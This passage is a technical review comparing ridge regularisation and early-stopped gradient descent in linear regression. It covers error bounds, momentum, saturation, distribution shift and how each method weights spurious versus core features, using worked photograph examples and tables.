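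The cutoffs for the two methods come from almost the same rule. The noise that the model has fitted is roughly (σ²/n) Σ min(1, ts), where the sum approximates the number of directions fitted so far and 1/λ replaces t for ridge. The cutoff comes when this noise exceeds a fixed fraction of 1/t. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, past the cutoff, the expected error has a lower bound that keeps growing as t increases or λ decreases. The formula for this bound is also the same for both methods.

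For the family of curves that includes their V-shaped example, the error at the cutoff shrinks in proportion to (σ²/n)^(2/3), a rate that no method can improve on across the whole family. The analysis shows that both methods can be nearly optimal and provides a stopping rule that needs no held-out data. Two errors can lie below similar upper bounds and still differ greatly, so the analysis doesn't bound the ratio of the two methods' errors. Ali and colleagues' theorems compare the errors directly.

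### What momentum changes

Many training programs add momentum to gradient descent, so that each step repeats part of the previous one. In the limit of small steps, a coordinate then moves like a ball rolling into a bowl with friction μ:

b″ + μb′ = s(b̂ − b),

where b′ is the coordinate's speed and b″ its acceleration. Progress early in training is proportional to t² instead of t. Wang and colleagues accordingly pair the methods by λ = 2/t², where t is now the number of steps multiplied by the square root of the step size. A penalty of 0.005 corresponds to t = 20 with momentum and t = 200 without it.

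Wang and colleagues state that the error of early stopping with momentum is at most 1.54 times that of ridge at this pairing, and at most 1.035 times when both methods are at their best settings and the true weights have no preferred direction. In their simulation, the largest ratio along the path was 1.11, compared with 1.37 for plain gradient flow. Momentum therefore seems to bring early stopping closer to ridge.

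But the simulation gave each direction its own friction, close to 2√s, the minimum that prevents overshooting. Standard momentum uses the same friction in every direction, so the inequality behind the 1.54 bound can fail. With μ = 2 and s = 0.01, 91% of the fit is still missing under momentum at t = 20, compared with 33% under ridge with λ = 0.005. Without label noise, momentum's squared error along that direction is about 7.4 times ridge's. The friction is so strong relative to s that the coordinate moves as it would under plain gradient flow at half the speed. The proof of the 1.035 bound uses the same pairing, so it also needs friction suited to each direction.

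Sheng and Ali analysed standard momentum with the friction set by the smallest eigenvalue. Their bound on the ratio of the lowest errors grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The eigenvalue ratio is 19 for the photographs, which puts the bound above 60, though they suspect this bound is much larger than necessary.

Nesterov's accelerated method is a variant of momentum in which friction falls as training continues. Its lowest average error is at most 1.5991 times that of ridge. But no constant bounds the ratio of the two errors along the whole path, because the fitted coordinates oscillate around their final values and settle slowly. With λ = 1/t², the squared bias of Nesterov's method falls like 1/(t√s)³ along a strong direction, while that of ridge falls like 1/(t√s)⁴. The error can rise and fall repeatedly during training, so stopping at the first dip may miss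 a lower one.

### When the test data differ

The 1.69 bound on the error in the weights holds for any true weights, and so does the bound for predictions on the training inputs. For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove a bound with the same constant for plain gradient flow and any test covariance, which seems to include shifted test data. They prove this only on average over true weights with no preferred direction, and could not determine whether it holds for each set of true weights.

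Averaging over the true weights matters because errors along different directions can cancel or reinforce each other on new inputs, so the expected squared prediction error contains products of the errors along two directions as well as their squares. If the true coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero, these products average to zero and the one-direction inequalities are enough, but the products remain when the true weights are fixed.

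The assumption that the true signal has no preferred direction fails when features are divided into core and spurious. If the object is the core feature and the background is spurious, only the object has a nonzero true weight. Averaging over signals in all directions includes many in which the background determines the label and the object does not.

The 1.69 bound still holds for any true weights when the shift changes only the correlation between object and background and leaves both variances at 1. The sum and difference then remain uncorrelated in the test data, so the products have no effect.

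The average result can fail when the variances change as well. Suppose the true weights are 1 for the object and 0 for the background, and that blueness in the test photographs always equals 20/9 times the object input. Ridge with λ = 1 gives the object too little weight and the background too much, but averaged over the label noise, the two errors cancel exactly on these photographs. Under gradient flow at t = 1 they do not cancel. With 1,000 training photographs and noise variance 1, the expected squared prediction error of early stopping is about 80 times that of ridge. More training photographs would raise this ratio, because they reduce the error from noise but not the bias of early stopping. This test set is contrived, but it shows that the average result does not hold for every combination of true weights and test covariance.

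The two methods can also have similar errors but rely on the background to different degrees. With ten photographs and true weights of 1 and 0, their errors at t = 1 and λ = 1 differ by about 7%, but early stopping gives the background an expected weight of 0.38, about a third more than ridge's 0.28.

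## When do their prediction errors differ, and which is better?

Early stopping predicts better when most of the signal lies along high-variance directions, and ridge regularisation predicts better when the signal is about equally strong along every direction. Where ridge is better, it reduces the error by at most a constant factor relative to early stopping, but the advantage of early stopping can keep growing with the number of training examples. These comparisons assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution and that each method uses its best setting.

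### Where the signal lies

The photograph example can show both cases. As before, there are ten photographs and the noise has variance 1. We consider the expected squared prediction error on photographs with the same variances and correlation. The true weights have length 1 in both rows of the table.

| True weights | Location of the signal | Best ridge | Best early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Equal along sum and difference | 0.124 (λ = 0.2) | 0.131 (t = 1.35) |
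| 0.71 and 0.71 | Sum only | 0.110 (λ = 0.2) | 0.097 (t = 1.5) |

In the first row, the best penalty is 0.2 along both directions, so a single ridge penalty is best for both, and no stopping time gives as low a prediction error.

In the second row, the difference carries only noise, so a good method should keep only the sum. Ridge keeps 90% of the least-squares fit along the sum and 33% along the difference. Early stopping keeps 94% and 14%, because it separates strong directions from weak ones more sharply.

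When a core feature and a spurious one have equal variances, the signal splits equally between their sum and difference, whatever their correlation. Ridge therefore does better on the simplest problem that includes a spurious feature, though only by about 5% here.

### A guarantee for early stopping

With many directions, the gap can be much larger, but only when early stopping is the better method. Wu and colleagues prove that for every ridge penalty λ ≥ 0, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent has at most a constant multiple of ridge's excess risk. Excess risk is the expected squared prediction error on a new example, minus the part caused by noise that no model can predict.

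This extends the 1.69 bound, which Ali and colleagues could prove for new inputs only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. Wu and colleagues allow the signal to have any strength along each direction. Their theorem still averages over true weights whose coordinates are uncorrelated, such as coordinates of fixed size with random signs, but they regard this as a technical convenience. Their more general bound has a constant that can exceed 1.69 and that they do not calculate.

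The setting has four main conditions:

- The label is a linear function of the inputs plus noise.
- The inputs, once rescaled to variance 1 along each direction, are independent across directions and rarely take extreme values. Normally distributed inputs qualify.
- The variance of the signal is at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance.
- Training and test examples come from the same distribution.

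The last condition excludes shifted test data, so the theorem is consistent with the result on the contrived test set, where early stopping had about 80 times ridge's error.

The proof rests on a formula that describes ridge's excess risk up to constant factors. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances along the directions in the whole population, rather than in the training sample, and let aᵢ be the true coordinates. The formula is

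λ̃² Σ_{i≤k} aᵢ²/sᵢ + Σ_{i>k} sᵢaᵢ² + σ²D/n,

where k is roughly the number of directions with a variance above λ̃.

The quantity λ̃ is the effective regularisation:

λ̃ = λ + (1/n) Σ_{i>k} sᵢ.

The effective penalty exceeds λ because many weak directions together act as an additional penalty. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, which also have 100,000 uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 0.01. These variances add up to 1,000, and dividing by the number of photographs gives an additional penalty of 1. This penalty remains even when λ is zero.

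D is the effective dimension, which measures how many directions' worth of noise the model fits:

D = k + Σ_{i>k} (sᵢ/λ̃)².

The first term of the risk formula is the signal that shrinkage removes from the k strong directions. The second is the signal along the weak directions, which the model mostly misses, and the third is the noise it has fitted.

Wu and colleagues show that the same formula, with 1/t in place of λ, is an upper bound on gradient descent's error. They can adapt the earlier analysis of ridge because the direction-by-direction penalties that match gradient descent never exceed 2/t. The formula is also a lower bound on ridge's error as long as D is well below n, so setting t = 1/λ gives the result. If D is comparable to n, ridge's error is at least a constant multiple of the noise variance, and gradient descent can match this by stopping at t = 0 and predicting zero.

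For gradient descent, however, the formula gives only an upper bound on the error. The actual error can be much lower, because the formula's first term includes a loss of signal along strong directions, and early stopping largely avoids that loss.

### Saturation

Along a strong direction, ridge leaves out a fraction of the fit close to λ/s, while the fraction gradient flow leaves out shrinks exponentially. If the signal lies mainly along strong directions, ridge needs a very small λ to recover it, but a small λ makes the model fit more noise along many weaker directions.

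Wu and colleagues demonstrate the extra error with a family of problems in which the variances follow a power law, sᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1. Direction i of the signal contributes sᵢaᵢ² = i^(−γ) to the label's variance, so a large γ concentrates the signal in the first few directions. The noise has variance 1.

Take ridge first. When γ is greater than 1 + 2α, most of the squared bias comes from the strongest directions and is proportional to λ². The number of directions with variance above λ is about λ^(−1/α), so the fitted noise is about λ^(−1/α)/n. Balancing the two gives a penalty of about n^(−α/(1+2α)) and an error of about

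n^(−2α/(1+2α)).

This rate doesn't depend on γ, so although concentrating the signal further makes the problem easier, ridge's error no longer falls any faster with n. This limit is called saturation.

For early stopping, suppose that training has fitted about m directions, where m is roughly t^(1/α). The strong directions now contribute almost nothing to the bias. What remains is mostly the signal beyond direction m, which is about m^(−(γ−1)), and the fitted noise is m/n. The balance comes at m = n^(1/γ), with an error of about

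n^(−(γ−1)/γ).

This error keeps improving as γ grows, and no method can guarantee a faster rate across problems of this kind. Ridge achieves the same rate when γ is at most about 1 + 2α, so saturation affects only signals more concentrated than that.

For example, suppose α = 1.5 and γ = 10, so that 99.9% of the signal's variance lies along the first direction. The exact formulas give these errors on the training inputs, in millionths.

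| Training examples | Best ridge | Best early stopping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,430 | 333 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 47 | 5.7 | 8.2 |

With a million examples, the best ridge penalty is 0.0034. This penalty removes about 0.3% of the first coordinate, which accounts for a quarter of ridge's error. The other three quarters comes from noise, because at this low penalty ridge fits about 35 directions' worth of it. Early stopping does best at about t = 11, when it has fitted about five directions' worth of noise and is missing about 0.001% of the first coordinate.

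With the usual calibration, λ = 1/t, evaluated at that stopping time, ridge would have more than 1,000 times the error of early stopping. Nearly all of ridge's error would come from shrinking the first coordinate.

Wu and colleagues describe this gap as "polynomially worse", meaning that the ratio grows like a power of n. In the example the power is 0.15, so the ratio only roughly doubles each time the training set becomes 100 times larger. Within this family the power is always below 1/(1 + 2α), and therefore below one third. The gap also requires many weak directions. In the photograph example, where the signal lies only along the sum, ridge with λ = 0 fits just one unnecessary direction, which at most doubles the error from noise.

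Statisticians had long suspected that early stopping avoids saturation. Wu and colleagues credit Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto with observing this in 2007 from the best upper bounds then available. Comparing upper bounds could not prove an advantage over ridge, because ridge's true error might have been lower than its bound, a possibility that the lower bound for ridge rules out.

### When ridge is the best possible method

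*Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that gradient descent with the optimal penalty gets arbitrarily close to a benchmark error, while early stopping without a penalty can match the benchmark only in degenerate cases.

The benchmark is ridge regression with the penalty λ* = σ²p/(nr²), where p is the number of weights and r² the average squared length of the true weight vector. Stark and Steinberger assume that the signal is spread evenly over all directions on average, so the same penalty is best in every direction. Tuned ridge then has the lowest average error of any method that works by rescaling the least-squares coordinates. If the weights and noise are also normally distributed, tuned ridge is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no method has a lower average error.

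Gradient descent on the ridge objective converges to the ridge solution, so with penalty λ* it approaches the benchmark. Early stopping without a penalty can match that solution only if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Otherwise it does not reach the benchmark, unless the test data don't vary along the directions where the two solutions differ.

None of this conflicts with Wu and colleagues' results. Stark and Steinberger note that their own results no longer hold if the true weights point along the leading direction, which is close to the case where ridge saturates. The theorems also describe gaps of different sizes. By Sheng and Ali's bound, early stopping misses the benchmark by less than 8% on average when the signal is evenly spread. The abstract's conclusion that early stopping cannot be "nearly statistically efficient" is therefore too strong, unless a gap of a few per cent matters.

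Which method predicts better depends on how the signal is spread across the directions. An even spread is a neutral assumption, but it can skew the comparison. Labels often correlate most with the leading directions, as the work on principal components found, and this shifts the comparison in favour of early stopping. Jolliffe gives examples that do not fit this pattern, in which low-variance directions are useful.

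### Tuning over a limited set of candidates

Analysts don't know the best penalty in advance, so they usually try a finite list and keep the candidate that predicts best on held-out data. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2022), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, study whether this changes which method predicts better. They still assume an evenly spread signal, under which perfectly tuned ridge would predict better, and give each method k candidates. For ridge these are evenly spaced penalties between a known minimum and 1, and for gradient descent they are the first k steps.

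Gradient descent has lower prediction error than ridge when the eigenvalues decay slowly (as i^(−α) with α below 1), there are enough nonzero eigenvalues, and the noise is low. If the eigenvalues decay faster, ridge has lower error once k is large enough.

The spacing of the candidates explains much of this. If k = 100 and the minimum penalty is 0.01, the ridge candidates are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. Richards and colleagues would then set the step size to 1, so step j has training time j and corresponds to a penalty of about 1/j. If the best penalty is near 0.025, the closest ridge candidates are 0.02 and 0.03, while steps 39 to 41 correspond to 0.0256, 0.0250 and 0.0244. Low noise makes the best penalty small, and the gradient descent candidates are densest at small penalties.

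When the eigenvalues decay slowly, there are many weak directions, and ridge and early stopping shrink these almost identically at λ = 1/t. Trying a finer set of values for λ or t then helps more than the exact form of the shrinkage. When the eigenvalues decay quickly, strong directions account for more of the error, and no stopping time closely reproduces the ridge factor along those directions.

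In the favourable case, gradient descent can outperform ridge by an arbitrarily large factor, but this factor compares only each method's excess error over perfectly tuned ridge. If both errors are within a fraction of a per cent of that baseline, a tenfold difference in the excess has little practical effect. The error is also that of the weights on fixed training inputs, rather than of predictions on new data. Ridge is also easier to beat when its candidate penalties are evenly spaced, although Richards and colleagues prove that gradient descent still does better under slow decay when they are evenly spaced on a log scale. A second search around the best candidate can remove most of ridge's disadvantage, but it requires more ridge fits.

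### Using a penalty and stopping early together

An analyst can also run gradient descent on the ridge objective and stop before it converges. In the limit of small steps, the fraction of the least-squares fit along a direction is then

[s/(s + λ)] × [1 − exp(−(s + λ)t)].

With an evenly spread signal, the best fraction is s/(s + λ*). If λ is at least λ*, the fraction rises towards a limit no higher than the best value. Every step then reduces the average error, so stopping early can only increase it. If λ is below λ*, the fraction eventually passes the best value, so stopping early can help. Stark and Steinberger prove the first case for a constant step size, and Sonthalia and colleagues independently prove both cases for general step-size schedules.

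The best stopping time for a single direction follows from setting the two fractions equal:

t = log[(λ* + s)/(λ* − λ)]/(s + λ).

For the ten photographs with true weights of 1 and 0, λ* is 0.2. With no penalty, the best stopping times are 1.2 for the sum and 4.1 for the difference. With λ = 0.1 they are 1.5 and 5.5, and both grow without limit as λ approaches 0.2. Sonthalia and colleagues get a practical estimate from the formula by setting s to the average nonzero eigenvalue.

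A simulation tested the theory on 40 examples with 100 features, where the population variance of feature j was proportional to 1/j². The noise variance was 0.1225 and each true weight had variance 0.01, so the best ridge penalty was 0.1225/(40 × 0.01) = 0.30625. The results were averaged over 800 random sets of true weights and noise.

| Penalty | Did stopping early reduce the error? |
|---|---|
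| 0 | Yes |
| 0.06125 | Yes |
| 0.30625 (the optimum) | No |
| 0.49 | No |

At the two smaller penalties, the error at the best stopping time was similar to that of ridge trained fully with the optimal penalty. The same pattern appeared with real images from MNIST and CIFAR10 as inputs and simulated labels. Stopping early still helped somewhat when the penalty was half the optimum, but not when it was 1.5 times the optimum. One exception was a schedule whose step sizes shrank so quickly that training never fitted much noise. With that schedule, stopping early did not help even without a penalty.

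Stark and Steinberger prove that, averaged over evenly spread signals, no choice of penalty, step size and stopping time has a lower error than fully trained ridge at λ*. For that average, this rules out the suggestion by Sonthalia and colleagues that a smaller penalty combined with early stopping might outperform the optimal penalty alone. On the photographs, λ = 0.1 with the best stopping time has a prediction error of 0.126. This is lower than the error for stopping alone (0.131) or for λ = 0.1 without stopping (0.130), but higher than the error for λ = 0.2 (0.124).

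For a particular signal, the combination can still predict better than tuned ridge, since stopping alone does so when the signal lies along the sum. Often, though, the reason to combine the methods is to save computation. Solving a ridge problem exactly takes about np × min(n, p) operations, while one step of gradient descent takes about np. On a large dataset, Stark and Steinberger therefore recommend estimating λ* from the data and then running penalised gradient descent for as long as computing resources allow. More training never increases the average error if the estimate is too high, but it may eventually do so if the estimate is too low.

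### One pass through the data

Large models are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch instead of computing the gradient on the whole training set. Most theoretical comparisons concern a version that uses each example once. The step size and averaging or shrinking the later steps regularise this version, and the single pass limits how much it can learn.

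Zou, Wu and colleagues, in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, compare one-pass training with ridge by the number of examples each needs to reach the same excess risk. When the eigenvalues decay slowly and the signal is not much stronger than the noise, one-pass training needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than ridge. On some problems, ridge needs nearly the square of the number one-pass training needs. But one-pass training does badly when an important signal lies along a very weak direction, because each example moves the weights only slightly in that direction. In that case, ridge can use a tiny penalty, and ordinary gradient descent can keep training.

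Wu and colleagues find that neither one-pass training nor ordinary gradient descent is always better. If the eigenvalues decay quickly and without large gaps, as in a strict power law, gradient descent is never worse by more than a constant factor and can be much better. One-pass training does better in their counterexample, which has one useful direction of variance n^(−0.9) and at least n² very weak ones whose variances add up to about 1. The weak directions act as a penalty of about 1/n that gradient descent cannot remove by training, so its error falls no faster than n^(−0.2), while the error of one-pass training falls almost as fast as 1/n.

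This advantage appears only at enormous sample sizes. At a million examples, the shrinkage formulas imply that one-pass training would still miss almost 90% of the useful coordinate, while fully trained gradient descent would miss only about 20%.

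## Which of two correlated features does a penalised or early-stopped model lean on?

When a core feature and a spurious feature have equal variance, ridge regularisation and early stopping both give the core feature more weight, but they also give the spurious feature some weight that full least squares would not. If the spurious feature has the larger variance, a model with a strong penalty or very early stopping can give it most of the weight. If the core feature has a much larger variance, the spurious feature gets little weight at any penalty strength or stopping time.

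### Two features of equal variance

Suppose that the label of each photograph equals the object input, with no noise, so the true weights are 1 for the object and 0 for the background. Both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is now 0.8, so the sum direction has variance 1.8 and the difference direction 0.2. With unlimited photographs, least squares recovers the true weights exactly. Any weight on the background therefore comes from the regularisation. (With noise, the comparison changes.)

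The true weight vector has the same coordinate, 1/√2, along both directions. If a method keeps a fraction g₊ of the fit along the sum and g₋ along the difference, the weights are

core weight = (g₊ + g₋)/2

spurious weight = (g₊ − g₋)/2.

Fitting the sum of the two features raises both weights equally, and fitting their difference moves weight from the background to the object. Ridge and early stopping both fit the sum first, so the background weight is positive until the fit is complete. The object weight is always larger, by exactly g₋.

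Substituting the shrinkage factors gives these spurious weights:

ridge: 0.8λ/[(1.8 + λ)(0.2 + λ)]

gradient flow: [exp(−0.2t) − exp(−1.8t)]/2.

With either method, the weight on the background feature is zero under total restraint and under none, and it peaks in between. The peak is 0.25 for ridge, at λ = 0.6, and 0.34 for gradient flow, at t = 1.37. The covariance that the background induces between output and label is 0.8 times this weight, so it peaks at 0.20 for ridge and 0.27 for gradient flow.

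Ridge uses the background because its penalty is smaller when the weight is split across two features than when it is all on one. Changing the weights on the object and background from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2) cuts their squared length from 1 to 0.68 but raises the loss only from 0 to 0.016, because the background usually makes up for the object's smaller weight. For any λ above 0.05, the penalty falls by more than the loss rises.

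Gradient flow has no weight penalty, but it starts by moving each weight at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the label, which is 1 for the object and 0.8 for the background. The background weight grows as long as it is below 0.8 × (1 − the object weight), because until then the background helps predict the part of the label that the model has not yet fitted. The background weight peaks when the object weight is 0.58, at 0.8 × (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.34.

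A stronger correlation raises the peak spurious weight and makes the model rely on the spurious feature for longer. At a correlation of 0.5, the peaks are 0.13 for ridge and 0.19 for gradient flow, and at 0.95 they are 0.36 and 0.44. Gradient flow takes until time 11.5 to bring the spurious weight below 0.05 when the correlation is 0.8, and until about 46 when the correlation is 0.95.

### Equal error, unequal reliance

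Whether ridge or early stopping relies more on the background feature depends on how we pair the penalty λ with the stopping time t. To compare them fairly, we can choose λ and t so that both models put the same weight on the core feature.

| Core weight | Ridge: spurious weight | Gradient flow: spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 (λ = 2.44) | 0.19 (t = 0.32) |
| 0.50 | 0.25 (λ = 0.60) | 0.32 (t = 0.97) |
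| 0.75 | 0.17 (λ = 0.15) | 0.25 (t = 3.48) |
| 0.90 | 0.08 (λ = 0.04) | 0.10 (t = 8.05) |

Early stopping puts more weight on the spurious feature than ridge does in every row. Because the core weights are equal, the two shrinkage factors have the same total under both methods. Early stopping separates strong directions from weak ones more sharply, so its factors are further apart.

The usual calibration, λ = 1/t, gives a different ranking late in training. Early stopping puts more weight on the spurious feature than ridge does until about t = 4.3, and less afterwards. At t = 10 its spurious weight is 0.07, against 0.14 for ridge at λ = 0.1, because by then it has fitted 86% of the difference and ridge only 67%.

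The 1.69 bound from Ali and colleagues allows such differences, which remain even when the errors are equal. Ridge at λ = 0.73 and gradient flow at t = 1 are both at a squared distance of 0.35 from the true weights. Gradient flow gives the background more weight than ridge does (0.33 versus 0.25), but its larger object weight (0.51 versus 0.46) offsets the added error.

The consequences appear only on shifted test data. The next table gives the expected squared prediction error when ridge and early stopping both put a weight of 0.5 on the core feature.

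| Correlation in the test data | Ridge, λ = 0.6 | Gradient flow, t = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| −0.8 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

With the object's weight at 0.5, a background weight of 0.4 would give the lowest error on data like the training data. Early stopping comes closer to that value, so it predicts better before the shift and worse after it. Someone choosing between the models by their error on held-out photographs from the training source would therefore pick the one that relies more on the background.

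### A spurious feature on a larger scale

Now multiply the background input by k, which multiplies its variance by k². At the start of training, each weight grows in proportion to the covariance between its input and the label, which is 1 for the object and 0.8k for the rescaled background. The model then multiplies the background weight by an input that is itself k times larger. In the original units, the early prediction is proportional to

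x₁ + 0.8k²x₂.

The ratio of the background's initial contribution to the object's is therefore k² times the correlation. Ridge regression with a very large λ gives the same ratio. The background contributes more than the object once k exceeds 1.12, and at k = 3 it contributes 7.2 times as much.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a parallel condition for a simplified neural network in which separate parts process the core and spurious features. If the spurious attribute agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples, the spurious part grows faster at the start when the spurious feature's strength multiplied by 2α − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength. For a balanced attribute and label, 2α − 1 is their correlation, so strength corresponds to k². With 90% agreement the correlation is again 0.8, and the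 spurious part grows faster at the start if its feature is more than 25% stronger than the core one.

Fazla and Hashemi also prove that, under this condition, early training increases the expected loss on examples where attribute and label disagree. For instance, if k = 3, the photograph of a boat in dry dock has an object input of 1 and an original background input of −1, so its early prediction is proportional to 1 − 7.2, which has the wrong sign. The model's loss on this photograph rises while its average loss falls.

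The following table gives the weights at the point where each method's spurious weight peaks, converted back to the original units of the background.

| Scale k | Ridge: core, spurious | Gradient flow: core, spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.79, 0.06 (λ = 0.2) | 0.91, 0.07 (t = 3.24) |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.25 (λ = 0.6) | 0.58, 0.34 (t = 1.37) |
| 3 | 0.21, 0.53 (λ = 1.8) | 0.17, 0.66 (t = 0.36) |

At k = 3, the spurious weight is more than twice the core weight under ridge and almost four times as large under gradient flow. The larger scale also makes the spurious weight fall faster later in training, because it gives the weakest direction more variance. Gradient flow brings the spurious weight below 0.05 by t = 8.2 at k = 3, compared with t = 11.5 at k = 1.

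### When the core feature varies more

In the first row of the table, the object instead has nine times the variance of the background. The leading direction is now mostly the object, so the model fits most of the core weight before the spurious weight grows much. Regularisation still adds some spurious weight, which least squares would not, but never more than 0.07.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes standardising the inputs as the convention before ridge regression, but doing so here would remove this protection by cancelling the difference in variance that favours the object. It would move the problem from the first row to the second and raise ridge's largest spurious weight from 0.06 to 0.25. Standardisation does, however, prevent an arbitrary choice of units from favouring the background.

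A spurious feature may also have low variance because it is rare, as a metal token that appeared in 1% of X-rays would be. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses linear regression with a pattern that appears in a few training examples, and finds conditions under which a ridge penalty improves test accuracy and reduces the pattern's effect on the output.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, trace how a feature's frequency affects how fast a model learns it. They study linear networks on clustered data, where the spurious feature dominates the large clusters and the other clusters are small. If the cluster means are at right angles, the eigenvalue of a cluster's direction is its share of the data times the squared length of its mean, plus the average variance within clusters. For two clusters with shares of 0.9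 and 0.1, means of length 1 and a variance of 0.1 within each, the eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.2, so the model learns the larger cluster's direction five times as fast.

In this setting, the imbalance remains even after a full fit. If the clusters have opposite labels, the final weights have sizes 0.9 and 0.5, because the variance within clusters acts like a ridge penalty of 0.1. Reducing that variance to 0.001 brings both sizes close to 1.

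These results help to explain an apparent contradiction. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). One way they raise availability is to multiply the feature by a constant. Linear models showed almost no bias towards the more available feature, while networks with a nonlinear hidden layer preferred it even when it was less predictive. They also prove that a linear network has no availability bias.

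The proof assumes that examples of the same class barely differ. The data then vary along a single direction, so there is no weaker direction for regularisation to delay, and changing the scale cannot change the order of learning. Lim and colleagues consider this assumption risky because real examples of a class vary widely. A fully fitted linear model gives the same predictions at any scale, so results for such models do not show how a penalised or early-stopped model behaves.

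### Choosing a penalty for each feature

Rescaling a feature has the same effect as changing its penalty. If the background feature is multiplied by k and given weight b, its weight in the original units is β₂ = kb, and the penalty λb² equals (λ/k²)β₂². Multiplying a feature by 3 therefore divides its penalty by 9. The coefficient formula in Larsson and Wallin gives the same rule for normalisation: dividing a feature by its standard deviation multiplies its ridge penalty by the feature's variance.

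Under gradient flow, rescaling the background by a factor of k makes it learn as if its step size were k² times larger. The gradient for the rescaled weight is k times as large, and converting the weight back to the original units multiplies its movement by k again. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes this link between a rescaled objective and separate learning rates for each weight. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) analyses early-stopped least squares with a different step size for each feature, which makes it possible to slow the learning of one feature without changing its data.

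An analyst who knows that the background is spurious can use either control to favour the object. Let λ_c be the penalty on the core feature and λ_s the penalty on the spurious one. In the photograph example, ridge then gives

spurious weight = 0.8λ_c/[(1 + λ_c)(1 + λ_s) − 0.64].

With both penalties at 0.6, the spurious weight is 0.25. Raising only λ_s to 6 reduces it to 0.05 and raises the core weight from 0.50 to 0.60.

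The numerator of the spurious weight contains only λ_c, the penalty on the core feature. If λ_c is zero, the spurious weight is zero whatever λ_s is, and the core weight is 1. In this noise-free problem, ridge puts weight on the background only because it penalises the object. Exempting the object from the penalty therefore works better than any finite increase in the penalty on the background.

*Fast cross-validation for multi-penalty high-dimensional ridge regression* (van de Wiel, van Nee and Rauschenberger, 2020) provides software for this kind of model. It gives each type of medical data its own penalty and can leave inputs such as age or disease stage unpenalised. The model can be fitted by dividing each column of X by the square root of its penalty and running ordinary ridge, which is the rescaling rule in reverse. Repeating that for many combinations of penalties is slow, so the software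 computes one matrix per data type and reweights the matrices whenever the penalties change. A "preferential" version lets the analyst favour one data type over another. The preference has to come from outside the data, since a spurious feature also predicts well on held-out examples from the same source.

Outside knowledge can be wrong, however. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, worked on predicting patients' risk from correlated inputs, some of which doctors already recognised as risk factors. They considered leaving the recognised inputs unpenalised but rejected this as too strong an assumption in the experts' favour. Their alternative for one recognised and one unrecognised input is the penalty

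|β₂| + √(β₁² + β₂²),

where β₁ belongs to the recognised input. If the two inputs are perfectly correlated, only the total of the weights affects the fit. For a total of 1, the penalty is 1 with all the weight on the recognised input, about 1.21 with an even split and 2 with all of it on the other input. The model therefore drops the unrecognised input completely. Ridge with penalties of 0.6 and 6 would split the weight 10 to 1 and keep both.

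The new penalty still lets the model drop a recognised input that does not help predict the label. On one of two large medical tasks, the model's most important inputs matched the established risk factors with about ten times the average precision of the next best method, and on the other with about twice. The experiments measured agreement with the experts, which is evidence about spurious features only so far as the experts were right about the causes.

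Another option works without knowing which feature is spurious. *Diving into the shallows* (2017) shows that multiplying the gradient by a suitable matrix is the same as running ordinary gradient descent on linearly transformed features, and uses this to speed up learning in weak directions. Taken to its limit, the transformation gives every direction the same variance. In the photograph example, g₊ and g₋ would then always be equal, so the spurious weight would stay at zero. But regularisation would no longer hold back the weak directions more than the strong ones, which is what makes it useful when labels are noisy. The paper's method equalises the directions only partly.

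### How the favoured feature changes during training

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solve the training dynamics of a linear classifier with squared loss and find the same rise and fall of a spurious feature in a model with many inputs. Their examples form two clusters centred at opposite points, and a linear rule assigns the labels +1 and −1. The line joining the centres is nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the direction that determines the label. Each cluster therefore has a majority label, which makes cluster membership a spurious feature.

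Training uses a fresh example at every step, as if data were unlimited. Time is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. As the number of inputs grows, a few smooth equations describe the random path of the weights exactly, and simulations with 1,000 inputs follow them closely.

Let v be the squared distance of each centre from the origin (after Jain and colleagues' scaling), Δ the variance within clusters and η the learning-rate parameter. The two timescales are

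τ_M = 1/[η(v + Δ)] for the spurious direction

τ_R = 1/(ηΔ) for the true rule.

These are the usual 1/s timescales, adjusted for the learning rate, since the data have variance v + Δ along the line joining the centres and Δ along every other direction. In the main example v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the clusters are equally common, and the spurious feature alone classifies 90% of examples correctly. The timescales are about 0.12 and 20, so the model learns the spurious direction 161 times as fast as any other. It aligns almost perfectly with that direction first, and with the true rule much later.

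Alignment here means the angle between the weights and a direction. In Jain and colleagues' formula, the overlap between the weights and the spurious direction rises to its final value and stays there, but the angle still changes because the rest of the weight vector keeps growing. A model stopped between the timescale of the spurious direction and that of the other directions would therefore have learned the spurious direction and little else. Ridge regression can produce a similar model, since at λ = 1.27 it keeps 93% of the fit along the spurious direction and 7% along the others.

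Neural networks do not always make this change so cleanly. *Complexity Matters* reports that they keep spurious features in their internal representations even after learning the core feature well. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a simpler spurious feature is also present. The spurious feature eventually suppresses the core one, and always dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. In the linear example, by contrast, a perfect correlation would leave object and background with equal weights.

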